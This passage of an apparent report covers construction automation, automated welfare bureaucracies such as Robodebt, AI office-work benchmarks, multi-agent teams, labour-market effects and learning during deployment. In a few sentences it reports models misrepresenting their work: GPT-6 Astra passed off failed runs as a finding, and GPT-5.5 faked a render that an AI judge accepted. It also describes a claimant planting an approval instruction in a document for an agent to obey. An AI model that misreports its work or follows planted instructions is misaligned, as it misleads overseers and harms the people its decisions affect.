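The savings in the first four rows are optimistic, because much of each share pays for materials that a robot would also use. Printing replaces more of the house. Researchers at the University of Florida estimate that the framing, drywall and other elements it could replace make up roughly 20% of the cost of a new house. If ICON achieved its 40% reduction on all of that, the house would cost 8% less, a saving of about $34,000 on NAHB's average house. If the $20 target leaves out the price of the printer, a builder would need the savings from about 26 houses to pay for it.

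Automating every trade would save far more. Vernon calculates in *Rapid Construction Techniques* that robots which cut construction wages by 80% would make a new home about 25% cheaper. ICON's chief executive, Jason Ballard, expects robots and AI to halve the cost and time of construction. Labour is only about half of construction cost, so halving the total would require robots to do all the work for free or materials to become cheaper too. Vernon thinks robots could lower the price of materials. Potter is more doubtful, because efficient factories already make lumber, drywall and concrete about as cheaply per pound as anything people produce.

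### Robots on the site

Companies can bring robots to ordinary building sites or move the work into a factory where robots stay in one place. Machines that assemble whole structures on site are at an early stage. The architects Foster + Partners have only just secured funding to develop robots and drones for building in timber (Peacock, *Foster + Partners unveils plans for robot construction project*, 2026). On 2 December 2026, the London company All3 showed Mantis, a four-legged robot that it plans to use on German housing projects in 2027. Modern Robotics' *All3 unveils Mantis, a four-legged building-site robot* (2026) notes that nobody outside the company has checked its claims about savings.

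A robot on a building site first has to work out where it is. Salar al Khafaji, a founder of Monumental, says even an experienced mason needs instruments and string lines to decide where the first brick goes. He thinks fully autonomous home building is probably "a matter of decades" away.

### Moving the work into a factory

A factory offers fixed machines, dry materials and repetition, but it also adds costs because workers have to divide the house into pieces small enough for a lorry, strengthen them for the journey and join them again on site. Potter adds that a factory can usually serve only customers within about a day's drive. About 15 million cars are sold in the United States each year, but builders there produce only around a million single-family homes, and dozens of factories would have to share that housing market.

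Katerra was the most expensive attempt. The Californian company, founded in 2015 and later backed by SoftBank, tried to design buildings, make their parts and do the construction itself. It filed for bankruptcy in 2021. TBPN Digest's *Why construction productivity keeps falling* (2025), a summary of an interview with Potter, calls it a $2.3 billion failure and says its factories couldn't refine one product at high volume because each project and site was different. Katerra also bought architects and building firms while it was still setting up its factories, so its collapse is weaker evidence against a company that makes one kind of house. Similar enthusiasm for Sears kit homes and Lustron's post-war houses faded, according to Builder's *Will Manufactured and Modular Homes Ever Live Up to the Promise?*.

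Factories produce 84% of Sweden's detached houses, wholly or in part, according to Offsite Builder's *The Nordic Track*, which attributes this high share to consistent building codes and contracts. But Potter, in *Should US homebuilders emulate Sweden?*, finds little evidence that factories have made Swedish single-family homes cheaper or their builders more productive. He finds somewhat better evidence of savings for blocks of flats.

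Japanese factories made more than 15% of the country's nearly one million new homes in a single year (Rojc, 2017). That is about 150,000 homes, enough for long production runs, but the big manufacturers sell them largely on quality and earthquake resistance. In the US, homes delivered as modules or panels made up just 3% of single-family homes in 2025, according to NAHB's *Custom Home Building Share Rises in 2025*.

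American manufactured homes, the successors of the trailer home, are the best evidence that factories can cut prices. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *New manufactured homes can cost two-thirds less than other single-family homes* (2023) puts the price of a small one at 35% of that of a site-built house of the same size. Larger models with porches or garages, which are closer to an ordinary house, cost 73% as much as a site-built equivalent. Pew attributes the savings to efficient factories and to a single federal standard that replaces the many local codes.

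### Technology or regulation

That federal standard came out of Operation Breakthrough, a US government programme to industrialise house building. Congress ended the programme in 1976 because of its cost. Ivan Rupnik, an architecture scholar who studied the programme's records, concludes in The Star's *How to build a house like a Volvo* (2024) that the barriers to fast building were institutional, since manufacturers responded once they had one code to follow.

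Goolsbee and Syverson (2022), in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, find that value added per worker across the whole U.S. construction industry was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. The size of the fall depends heavily on how statisticians adjust for rising building prices. If they used the general price index instead, construction would nearly have kept pace with the rest of the economy.

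Goolsbee and Syverson therefore also counted houses. Builders completed 2.63 single-family homes per employee a year in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the late 2010s. Homes became larger, so the floor area built per employee rose, but only by about 0.5% a year. Productivity in the whole economy grew four times as fast. The industry's stock of equipment and other capital grew slightly faster than the economy's, so a shortage of investment doesn't explain the result.

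*Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023) blames land-use rules. In the paper's model, local authorities approve small projects more readily than large ones, so builders propose small projects. Their firms stay small because the same number of houses is harder to supervise when spread over many sites. A small firm has less reason to invest in technology, since it would use any improvement on only a few houses.

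History gives this argument some support. The number of homes built per American construction worker rose steeply from the mid-1930s to about 1970, often faster than the number of cars built per car worker, and fell after land-use rules began to spread. In the 1960s, builders put thousands of homes on a single tract, where a crew could repeat one job from plot to plot. Today two-fifths of the people who build new single-family homes work in firms with fewer than five employees, compared with 2% of manufacturing workers.

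House-building firms with at least 500 employees produce four times as many homes per employee as those with fewer than 20. Large firms may also build simpler houses on easier land, so D'Amico and colleagues assume that size causes only half of the difference in productivity. On that assumption, house building would be about 60% more productive if its firms were as large as manufacturers. They find a smaller effect when they compare places directly. Construction revenue per employee is just over 5% lower where rules are as strict as San Francisco's than where they are as strict as Atlanta's, although high prices in strict areas may hide a larger difference in output.

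Potter puts more weight on the work itself, though he also considers regulation a growing burden. Drywall, power tools, roof trusses and factory-made windows all saved labour, yet building costs kept rising faster than inflation. Construction productivity has also grown slowly in countries with different rules. Goolsbee and Syverson cite figures for 29 countries showing that it grew by an average of 0.4% a year between 1996 and 2019, compared with 1.6% across their economies, and fell in 16 of the countries.

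Land-use rules are a plausible reason why American construction productivity stopped rising around 1970, but they explain less about Sweden, where consistent codes and large factories have brought few clear savings on houses. Better robots could help small firms avoid some of their disadvantages. For example, Monumental's customers can order a single wall without buying a machine or owning a large estate. They would still need permission for each project, and in the US about 20,000 jurisdictions issue permits.

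## Administrative work and automated bureaucracies

A council office that issues building permits is a small bureaucracy. Max Weber, the German sociologist, listed the main features of bureaucracy in *Economy and Society* (1922). General rules govern its decisions, each office has its own area of responsibility, lower offices answer to higher ones, and officials keep written files. The same facts should lead to the same decision, whichever official handles the case. Weber compared a fully developed bureaucracy to a machine.

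Software can do a single clerical task in a bureaucracy, such as copying figures from a payslip into a form. It can also handle a whole case, from receiving an application to sending the payment, without any official looking at the file. At the largest scale, it can run the daily work of the whole organisation, passing cases between offices and making the routine decisions in each. An organisation run this way is an automated bureaucracy, even if people still write its rules and hear appeals.

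### Automation before modern AI

Governments automated the handling of whole cases long before language models existed. In Britain, the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions, provided an official is responsible for its operation. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described the change in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), using the Dutch agencies that handle student grants and traffic fines as examples.

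| Type of bureaucracy | Who decides a case | What computers do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street-level | An official who meets the applicant | Store records | A social worker who visits a family |
| Screen-level | An official who fills in fields on a screen | Calculate, and limit the official's choices | A clerk who enters a student's income |
| System-level | Software that follows coded rules | Nearly everything | A speeding fine that starts with a roadside camera |

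In a system-level bureaucracy, the people who turn the law into software have most of the discretion that officials used to have. If they misread a rule, they harm everyone it applies to, not just the people on one caseworker's caseload. Speeding fines suit this arrangement because a camera supplies nearly all the facts. Benefits are harder to automate because entitlement depends on income, rent and family life, which can change from week to week.

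### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a largely automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to find people it had paid too much in benefits. The software compared the annual income in a person's tax records with the income the person had reported each fortnight while claiming. If the figures differed, the government asked for an explanation. If the person didn't reply or couldn't find payslips from years earlier, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

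Suppose someone earned $1,500 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The average over 26 fortnights is $750. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, the software finds an overpayment of

0.5 × ($750 − $100) = $325 a fortnight,

or $4,225 over 13 fortnights. The true overpayment is zero.

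The software did this arithmetic correctly, but the rule was wrong because Australian law based entitlement on what a person earned in each fortnight. The data matching also had faults, such as counting a job twice when the employer appeared under two names, but fixing them would have left the averaging in place.

Officials had used averaging before, usually after a person had reviewed the case. Robodebt removed most of those checks, and the number of letters rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. It also left claimants to disprove the debt. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law did not allow the method, yet the scheme ran until November 2019, when the government conceded a test case. The Federal Court later found that the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people without a legal basis and collected A$751 million of it. A royal commission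 in 2023 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Its findings mainly concerned ministers and senior officials, who had ignored or hidden the legal problem.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over their childcare allowances, and machine learning played a part. From 2013, a model trained on earlier correct and incorrect applications gave each new one a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model counted foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and that officials were not told why the selected applications had scored high.

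The model caused much of the unfairness in who was investigated, while the rules determined the size of the bills. Under the tax authority's reading of the law, parents who could not prove they had paid a small part of their childcare costs lost the right to the whole allowance. Someone who had received €12,000 and could not account for €200 might have to repay all €12,000. The country's highest administrative court supported this reading until October 2019. Officials also stopped payments to groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, before establishing whether each parent had done anything wrong.

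Even a perfectly accurate model would have ruined families, because those who had made small mistakes would still have faced the same bill. A person reviewed every selected case, but this helped little because officials were under pressure to find fraud and had no explanation of the score that they could question. A parliamentary inquiry published its findings as *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

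### Tests of office work

Rule-based software can handle a case only if the facts arrive in a standard form. Language models can also read a rambling letter, compare it with a scanned lease and draft a reply, so they extend automation to much of the work that earlier software left to clerks. Researchers have built several tests of how well language models do this work.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations that people mostly do on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task takes an expert seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared a model's files with a person's without knowing which was which. They judged the files from the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be at least as good as the person's 47.6% of the time. The experts agreed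 with one another in only 71% of comparisons, so part of the score reflects taste. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 70.9% for GPT-5.2. It gave no GDPval result for its much stronger GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026).

Each GDPval task comes with complete instructions, and the model has one attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that depends on tacit knowledge, personal data, specialised company software or conversations with other people, and a benefits office relies on nearly all of these.

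The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, made up of 240 projects that freelancers had completed and that took a median of 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the finished job. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

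Part of this improvement came from better tools around the models, and the work was still expensive. Fable 5 could use up to $150 of computing on each project. If every project used the full amount, the computing for each accepted project would cost about $950 ($150 ÷ 0.158), while the freelancers charged $633 on average. Most projects finished below the limit, so the actual cost is lower, but a client would also have to pay someone to find the one result in six that was good enough.

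Many of these projects are animations, architectural drawings and product designs, which have little in common with clerical work. Epoch AI's test is closer to ordinary office work because Epoch used tasks its staff do regularly and judged the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements in October, but Epoch would have returned every piece of work for revision if an employee had submitted it. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these two newer models also fell short of the employee standard.

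Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. Hong and colleagues suggest that the economic effect of AI has lagged behind its test scores because a person still has to find and fix the errors in work that is two-thirds right. If so, small improvements could have large effects as AI becomes able to complete one task after another without such corrections.

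| Test | What the model has to do | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Match an expert's files, given complete instructions | 70.9% (December 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | Finish a freelance project to a client's satisfaction | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer through its screen | 72.6% (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) |
| Epoch AI's staff tasks | Meet the requirements set for an employee | 65% of requirements (October 2026) |
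| GDPx | Do difficult work in fields such as finance, law and chip design | 12% (early November 2026) |

An AI's ability to operate a computer is especially important in offices that run on old programs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists filling in online forms and updating customer records among the model's uses. The model takes about 40 minutes per OSWorld task, compared with 75 for its predecessor, and fails more than a quarter of the tasks.

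Few tests cover routine clerical work. *A benchmark map of the US economy*, by Mercor, which supplies experts to AI laboratories, finds meaningful coverage of only 21 of 51 office and administrative occupations. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) left government and insurance out of *GDPx* because they expect AI companies to earn most of their money elsewhere. The low GDPx score is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent could process a housing claim, which is much easier than designing a chip.

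### Possible and observed use

According to the 2023 ratings, language models could speed up about 90% of office and administrative work, but records of what people ask Claude to do show much less use. In an Anthropic survey, about 9,700 regular Claude users estimated what share of their tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Their estimates were higher than observed use in the same occupations but lower than the 2023 ratings. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work within a year.

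These people chose to use Claude, and about 30% of them had computing jobs, so they are a poor sample of clerks. Those with at least 15 years' experience put the share that AI could do about ten percentage points lower than beginners did. Many pointed to knowledge of context and to relationships, which hardly appear in written job descriptions.

How much work people hand over to AI also depends on the software around the model. Writing a blog post with Claude takes a median of 13 exchanges in a chat window, but only one instruction in Claude Code, which lets the model work on files by itself. A clerk whose employer provides only a chat window may therefore automate little, even if the model could do more.

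### The law on automated decisions

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. One exception is for decisions that a national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A country can therefore automate its benefit decisions, but only after passing a law to allow it.

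Having a clerk approve whatever the software recommends may not avoid the rule on automated decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks use to decide on loans. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it.

Germany's social code lets software issue a benefit decision unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. The office must also consider relevant facts from the claimant that the software would miss. Britain has loosened its restrictions. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most significant automated decisions as long as people can find out about them, contest them and ask for a person to intervene, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

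The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk and requires competent people to oversee them, but these duties have not yet taken effect. The United States has no general equivalent, but its Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that officials must offer a hearing with an impartial decision-maker before they stop someone's welfare payments. A White House memorandum of April 2025 directs federal agencies to provide human oversight and a way to appeal when AI has a major influence on people's rights or access to services.

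### One claim for help with rent

Consider an invented claim in Germany. A cleaner whose employer has cut her hours applies for help with her rent.

| Stage | What an agent can do | Whether the law requires a person |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Read the form and payslips, and ask for a missing lease | No |
| Evidence | Compare the payslips with tax records and query any differences | No, but the office must consider relevant facts that the software would miss |
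| Judgement | Apply the income rules and summarise anything unclear | Yes, if there is reason to handle the case individually |
| Payment | Calculate the amount and send it | No |
| Appeal | Assemble the file and draft a reply | Yes, once the case reaches a court, where a judge decides |

The tax records cover the months before her hours fell, so they show a higher income than the payslips. Robodebt's software would have treated the difference as a sign of overpayment. An agent that reads both documents can see that the dates differ and ask the employer to confirm the new hours. It could also get this wrong, so the office would want a record of the documents it relied on.

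A claimant mentions in her letter that her partner stays three nights a week. If he counts as part of the household, his income reduces her payment, but no formula settles whether he does. An AI agent can find similar cases and set out the arguments. An official should still decide and sign the result, because this uncertainty is a good reason to handle the case individually.

If the office refuses the claim, she can object, and an official will normally review the decision before she goes to court. Agents may add to the work at this stage, because a chatbot can now draft an objection in a minute. Writing one used to take an evening and some knowledge of the rules. An office that automates its decisions could therefore need more people to hear challenges to them.

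Automating most cases also saves less labour than the share of cases automated would suggest. Suppose an office receives 1,000 claims, of which 800 are simple and take a clerk half an hour each, while the other 200 take three hours each. The simple claims take 400 hours and the difficult ones 600, so software that handled every simple claim from start to finish would automate 80% of the cases but only 40% of the work.

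### Government use in 2025 and 2026

Most recent government AI projects help officials with tasks and leave the decision on each case to a person. In a British trial, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation by the Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that the time saved had made its staff more productive. In August 2025 OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT to US federal agencies for $1 each for a year. The deal made access easy but did not connect the model to the agencies' case files.

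In January 2026 Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, began a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to help decide whether certain treatments are necessary. Only a qualified clinician may refuse a request, but the companies earn a share of the money that refusals save, which gives them a reason to hurry the clinician's review. The Dutch affair is a warning about this arrangement, because officials there also had the final say and worked under pressure to find money.

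Albania went furthest in the formal title it gave an AI system. In September 2025, its prime minister appointed the system, called Diella, as minister for public procurement. The title doesn't show how much of the work Diella does, and a person remains legally responsible for the contracts.

Companies can replace staff, and reverse that decision, more freely than governments can. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive said that cutting costs had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna started recruiting people for customer service again.

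### Teams of agents

A single agent has trouble running a large office because it can process only a limited amount of text at once. Developers therefore divide the work between several agents, much as the officials Max Weber described divide it between offices. In one common design, a lead agent divides a job among other agents and combines their results. In another, agents work in sequence, with one reading applications, the next checking evidence and the next drafting letters. Developers often add a critic, an agent that reviews the work and sends it back.

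AI forecasters used the word "bureaucracy" for such arrangements before they were practical. In Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 looks like*, bureaucracies are networks of language models that pass text to one another and can together do more than any one of them. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had described a similar idea in 2016, an imaginary system called HCH in which a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, who can each consult further copies. Researchers often compared HCH to a vast bureaucracy with the same person at every desk. In this sense, a bureaucracy is a way to get better answers from limited workers, whether or not they do administrative work.

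Yubin Kim and colleagues compared teams of AI agents with single agents in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). On financial analysis, where agents could work on separate parts at once, a team with a central coordinator did 81% better than one agent. On tasks that required steps in a strict order, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. This suggests that teams should help an office more with processing many separate claims than with resolving one complicated dispute.

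Errors can spread through a team because each agent treats what it receives as fact. If the first agent reads a monthly income of €1,300 as €13,000, the second finds that it disagrees with the tax records, the third concludes that the claimant has hidden income, and the fourth writes a letter demanding repayment. A dishonest claimant could also write an instruction to approve the claim into a document, hoping that one agent obeys it and passes on the result. Kim and colleagues found that errors grew about 17-fold when agents worked independently and about fourfold when a coordinator checked their work.

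A critic reduces errors only if it can recognise them. Suppose an agent gets 5% of cases wrong and a critic catches 80% of its mistakes, which leaves 1% wrong. If the two run on the same model, they may share some blind spots. If the critic can never see half of the mistakes, and catches 80% of the rest, the remaining error rate is

5% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 3%.

Adding an AI critic improved agents' work on the Remote Labor Index, according to the Center for AI Safety. But when the center tried replacing its human judges with an AI judge, the AI passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom that did not match its actual 3D model. Detecting the fake required opening the 3D model in design software, which AI judges still do badly. Similarly, an automated office could accept a tidy but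 inaccurate case summary because nobody compared it with the documents behind it.

### White-collar employment

If agents were already replacing many office workers, the effect should eventually appear in employment figures. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 rate. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has gained 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to companies that stopped hiring, not to layoffs.

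The number of missing jobs depends heavily on the trend chosen for comparison. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, the institute's chief economist, uses the faster growth of 2015 to 2019 as the trend and gets about three million. Both estimates count jobs in whole industries, such as finance and professional services, so they leave out clerks in hospitals and government.

Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in these industries peaked in November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared. Businesses could not have reorganised around ChatGPT at once, so something else must have started the decline. Interest rates were rising, and many firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. The industries' output has continued to grow with fewer workers, which would happen if firms were automating work, but also if they had been overstaffed.

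The evidence for an effect of AI is stronger among young people. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. Anthropic found that people aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely to start a job in a highly exposed occupation than in 2022, though the result was only just statistically significant. It found no such fall among older workers. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds that among graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI, employment just after graduation fell by five percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying industries.

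Unemployment has not risen noticeably more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. Anthropic's method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it could have missed a smaller one. It could also miss graduates who never find a first job, because the survey records unemployed people by their previous occupation.

Employers might also respond to AI by holding down pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) estimates that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in the occupations that use Claude most, with no detectable change in employment. The fall was largest among low-paid service workers and absent among top earners. Programmers and analysts are well paid and among the heaviest users of AI, so this pattern makes it less likely that AI was the main cause.

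## Learning during deployment and the rate of improvement

A new clerk in a benefits office makes far fewer mistakes in her sixth month than in her first. The language model that helps her usually doesn't change as she uses it, because its developer sets its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) during training and doesn't update them until the next release.

Learning during deployment means that an AI system improves from the experience it gathers in real use. It could widen the gaps between the four applications, because work that machines already do on a large scale would supply the experience needed to do it better. People use the phrase for several processes, and a lesson spreads much further in some than in others.

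### Fleet learning

Fleet learning pools the experience of many machines to train one model that they all then run. Suppose a driverless taxi brakes late for a mattress in the road.

1. The car records what its sensors detected and what it did.
2. The company's software picks this recording out of thousands of hours of uneventful driving.
3. Engineers add it to the existing training data, often with simulated variations, and train a new version of the model.
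4. They test the new version on old cases, in simulation and then in a few cars.
5. Every car in the fleet receives it.

A taxi in another city should then handle mattresses as well as the one that met the first.

### Notes and memory

An AI agent can also keep notes on what it finds out and read them later. An agent that checks housing claims might note that one employer's payslips show pay before tax. When another payslip from that employer arrives, software searches the notes and adds the relevant one to the text that the model processes. The model's weights do not change, so staff can correct or delete a note without retraining the model, as *RADE* (2026), a paper on running language models safely, points out. Robots can also save and reuse skills and programs, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026).

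A note helps only if the agent writes it and finds it when it is needed. Luna, the agent that ran a shop in San Francisco, lost track of its own attendance policy. Notes also work better for facts than for physical skills, since a written reminder to hold tomatoes gently does not specify how much force a robot should use.

### Continual updating of the weights

In continual learning, training keeps adjusting the same weights as new data arrive. Each example shifts the weights slightly, so a good answer becomes more likely next time. But the same weights store everything else the model can do, so training on housing claims might make it worse at pensions. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Most updates change weights throughout the network, so the damage can build up while a model is in use, according to *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large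 Language Models* (2026). Engineers reduce it by mixing old examples with the new ones, or by limiting changes to the weights that earlier tasks depend on most.

### People learning to use the machine

The people who work with a machine improve too. Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, reported in *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes* (1936) that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Kenneth Arrow made this kind of learning part of the theory of economic growth in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962). He cited an ironworks at Horndal in Sweden, where output per hour rose by nearly 2% a year for 15 years without new investment.

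A restaurant with a frying robot can benefit in the same way even if the robot's software never changes, because the staff learn how full to load the bins and which jams they can clear themselves. The staff at the next restaurant to rent a robot have to learn most of this from scratch.

| Process | What changes | Who benefits from one lesson | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet learning | The model that all the machines share | Every machine in the fleet | Each new version needs testing |
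| Notes and memory | Stored text, skills or programs | Any agent with access to the store | The agent may not find the right note |
| Continual updating | The weights of a model already in use | Every copy that receives the update | New lessons can damage old skills |
| People learning | Habits and procedures | Mostly one workplace | Experienced staff leave |

Companies can combine these processes. For example, many machines can send their experience to one model whose weights change several times a day.

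### Robots that practise

Robots are a good test of learning during deployment, because people have written down so little of what a robot needs to know. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments at Physical Intelligence, which develops AI models for robots. Two-armed robots folded laundry, assembled cardboard boxes and made espresso. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes an operator took control to correct a mistake.

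A second model learned to estimate from camera images how much longer a job would take. The software used these estimates to label each action as helpful or unhelpful. The robots' main model then trained on the labeled actions from both good and bad attempts, and at work it was instructed to take only helpful actions.

On espresso and mixed laundry, jobs finished per hour more than doubled and failures fell by about half. This took little practice by the standards of machine learning. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts on four robots raised output by 50%. Box assembly needed more data, with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. Its output fell after the first round, then reached twice its original level after the second. Each round of training restarted from the original pre-trained model and used all the data gathered so far, because Amin and colleagues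 found that this prevented a gradual drift in behaviour.

Later experiments used more robots. *Learning While Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) pooled the experience of 16 robots to train one model for eight jobs, from restocking groceries to brewing tea. After a few hours of practice, the model succeeded 95% of the time on average.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes an experiment with up to 96 robots. Corrections by human operators first raised average success on five tasks from 36% to 81%. The robots then practised without corrections. When one failed, software took the last few seconds before the failure, searched every robot's successful attempts for similar moments, and gave the actions from those moments more weight in training. Average success rose to 97.3%, measured on two robots that had taken no part in the practice.

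One of the tasks was to pack a phone and its accessories into a box, which takes two to three minutes.

| Robots that practised | Boxes packed correctly |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 79.2% |
| 8 | Fewer than the starting model |
| 16 | 86.7% |
| 96 | 98.3% |

Practice with eight robots made the model worse, possibly because the robots did not succeed in enough different ways for the model to learn how to avoid its failures. On three of the tasks, adding more robots to the stage where humans corrected them eventually stopped helping or made the results worse, perhaps because the operators could not watch so many at once.

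The later practice still required a lot of human work. On one day, 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in just under seven hours. People labeled about 24 results a minute and reset the table after each attempt. A real packing line wouldn't need the resets, because it would bring the next box anyway, but somebody would still have to tell good boxes from bad ones.

### Software that trains on its users

Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, gets its labels from customers at no extra cost. Its Tab model suggests the next change while a programmer types, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified score. The model gains 0.75 points for a suggestion that the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one the user rejects, and scores zero if it suggests nothing. If *p* is the chance of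 acceptance, the average score for making a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

Cursor takes up to two hours to release a version and collect the responses for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. That works out to only about 1% more accepted suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer interruptions.

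Cursor also uses this method for Composer, a model that edits code on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al.) reports that Cursor can release a new version every five hours. In a comparison between versions, the newer version's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and dissatisfied replies from users were 3.13% less common. These gains are small for a product with so many users, though Composer had already trained extensively on simulated programming tasks.

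Continual learning has produced larger gains in a narrower job. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of Bosch data to predict when machines would need maintenance. Bosch introduced new product configurations, 25 in all, while older ones remained in production, and the machines generated too much data to keep for retraining. Continual-learning methods cut indicators of maintenance cost by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as a separate model for each configuration.

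### What more driving data can teach

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues trained 84 models at Waymo on 447,000 hours of driving to predict how cars, cyclists and pedestrians would move. Prediction error fell as a power law, so each tenfold increase in computing cut it by the same proportion, apart from a constant that did not shrink. Failures in simulated driving followed a similar trend. The best way to use ten times as much computing was to make the model about 4.3 times as large and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples.

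This is strong evidence that more data and computing improve driving software, but it does not show how much a driverless fleet learns from its own trips. The data came from 5.6 million miles driven by human safety drivers, and Baniodeh and colleagues excluded every mile that a car had driven itself. Waymo's driverless cars now cover the same distance in about ten days, though few of those miles include situations that are new to the software.

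### A simple model of growth

The next calculation is illustrative, and nobody has measured its constants for any of the four applications. Let *D* be the total experience gathered, such as miles driven, and let *E* be the error rate. Errors fall as experience grows:

*E* = *k* × *D*^(−α).

A larger α means faster learning. Fewer errors should also lead to more use, because customers and regulators trust the machines more. If *U* is the amount of use per year, then

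*U* = *c* × *E*^(−β),

where a larger β means that use responds more strongly to quality. Since *U* is also the amount by which *D* grows each year, combining the two equations gives

growth of *D* per year = constant × *D*^(αβ).

Everything then depends on the product αβ. The examples below use α = 0.5.

| αβ | Example | What happens to errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The fleet stays the same size | They halve each time the total years in service quadruple |
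| 0.5 | Halving errors doubles use | They halve each time the total years in service double |
| 1 | Halving errors quadruples use | They halve at regular intervals |
| Above 1 | Halving errors more than quadruples use | They halve at ever shorter intervals |

Above 1, the equation gives infinite experience at a finite date, which is impossible. In practice, growth would slow once the machines had taken most of the available work. Use would then stop rising, and errors would fall as slowly as they do with a fleet of constant size.

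With α = 0.5, halving the error rate takes four times as much total experience. Suppose a fleet drives 50 million miles in its first year. To halve its error rate, it needs a total of 200 million miles, or 150 million more. That would take three more years at the fleet's original size, or nine months if the fleet quadrupled. The next halving requires another 600 million miles, which would take the larger fleet three years.

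An α of 0.5 could result from the way hazards are distributed. Suppose one kind of hazard occurs every 10,000 miles, three kinds each occur every 100,000 miles, ten kinds each occur every million miles, and so on. Suppose also that the cars handle a hazard correctly once the fleet has encountered it. Each tenfold increase in experience then removes the most common remaining hazards and leaves about a third of the errors, as α = 0.5 implies.

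Learning was faster than this in the phone-packing experiment. Using six times as many robots, each practising for the same time, cut the failure rate from 13.3% to 1.7%, which gives an α of about 1.2. But the 1.7% comes from only two failures in 120 trials, so α could easily be as low as 0.5. Wright's figures for aeroplanes give an α of about 0.3, and at that rate total output has to grow more than eightfold to halve the labour per aeroplane.

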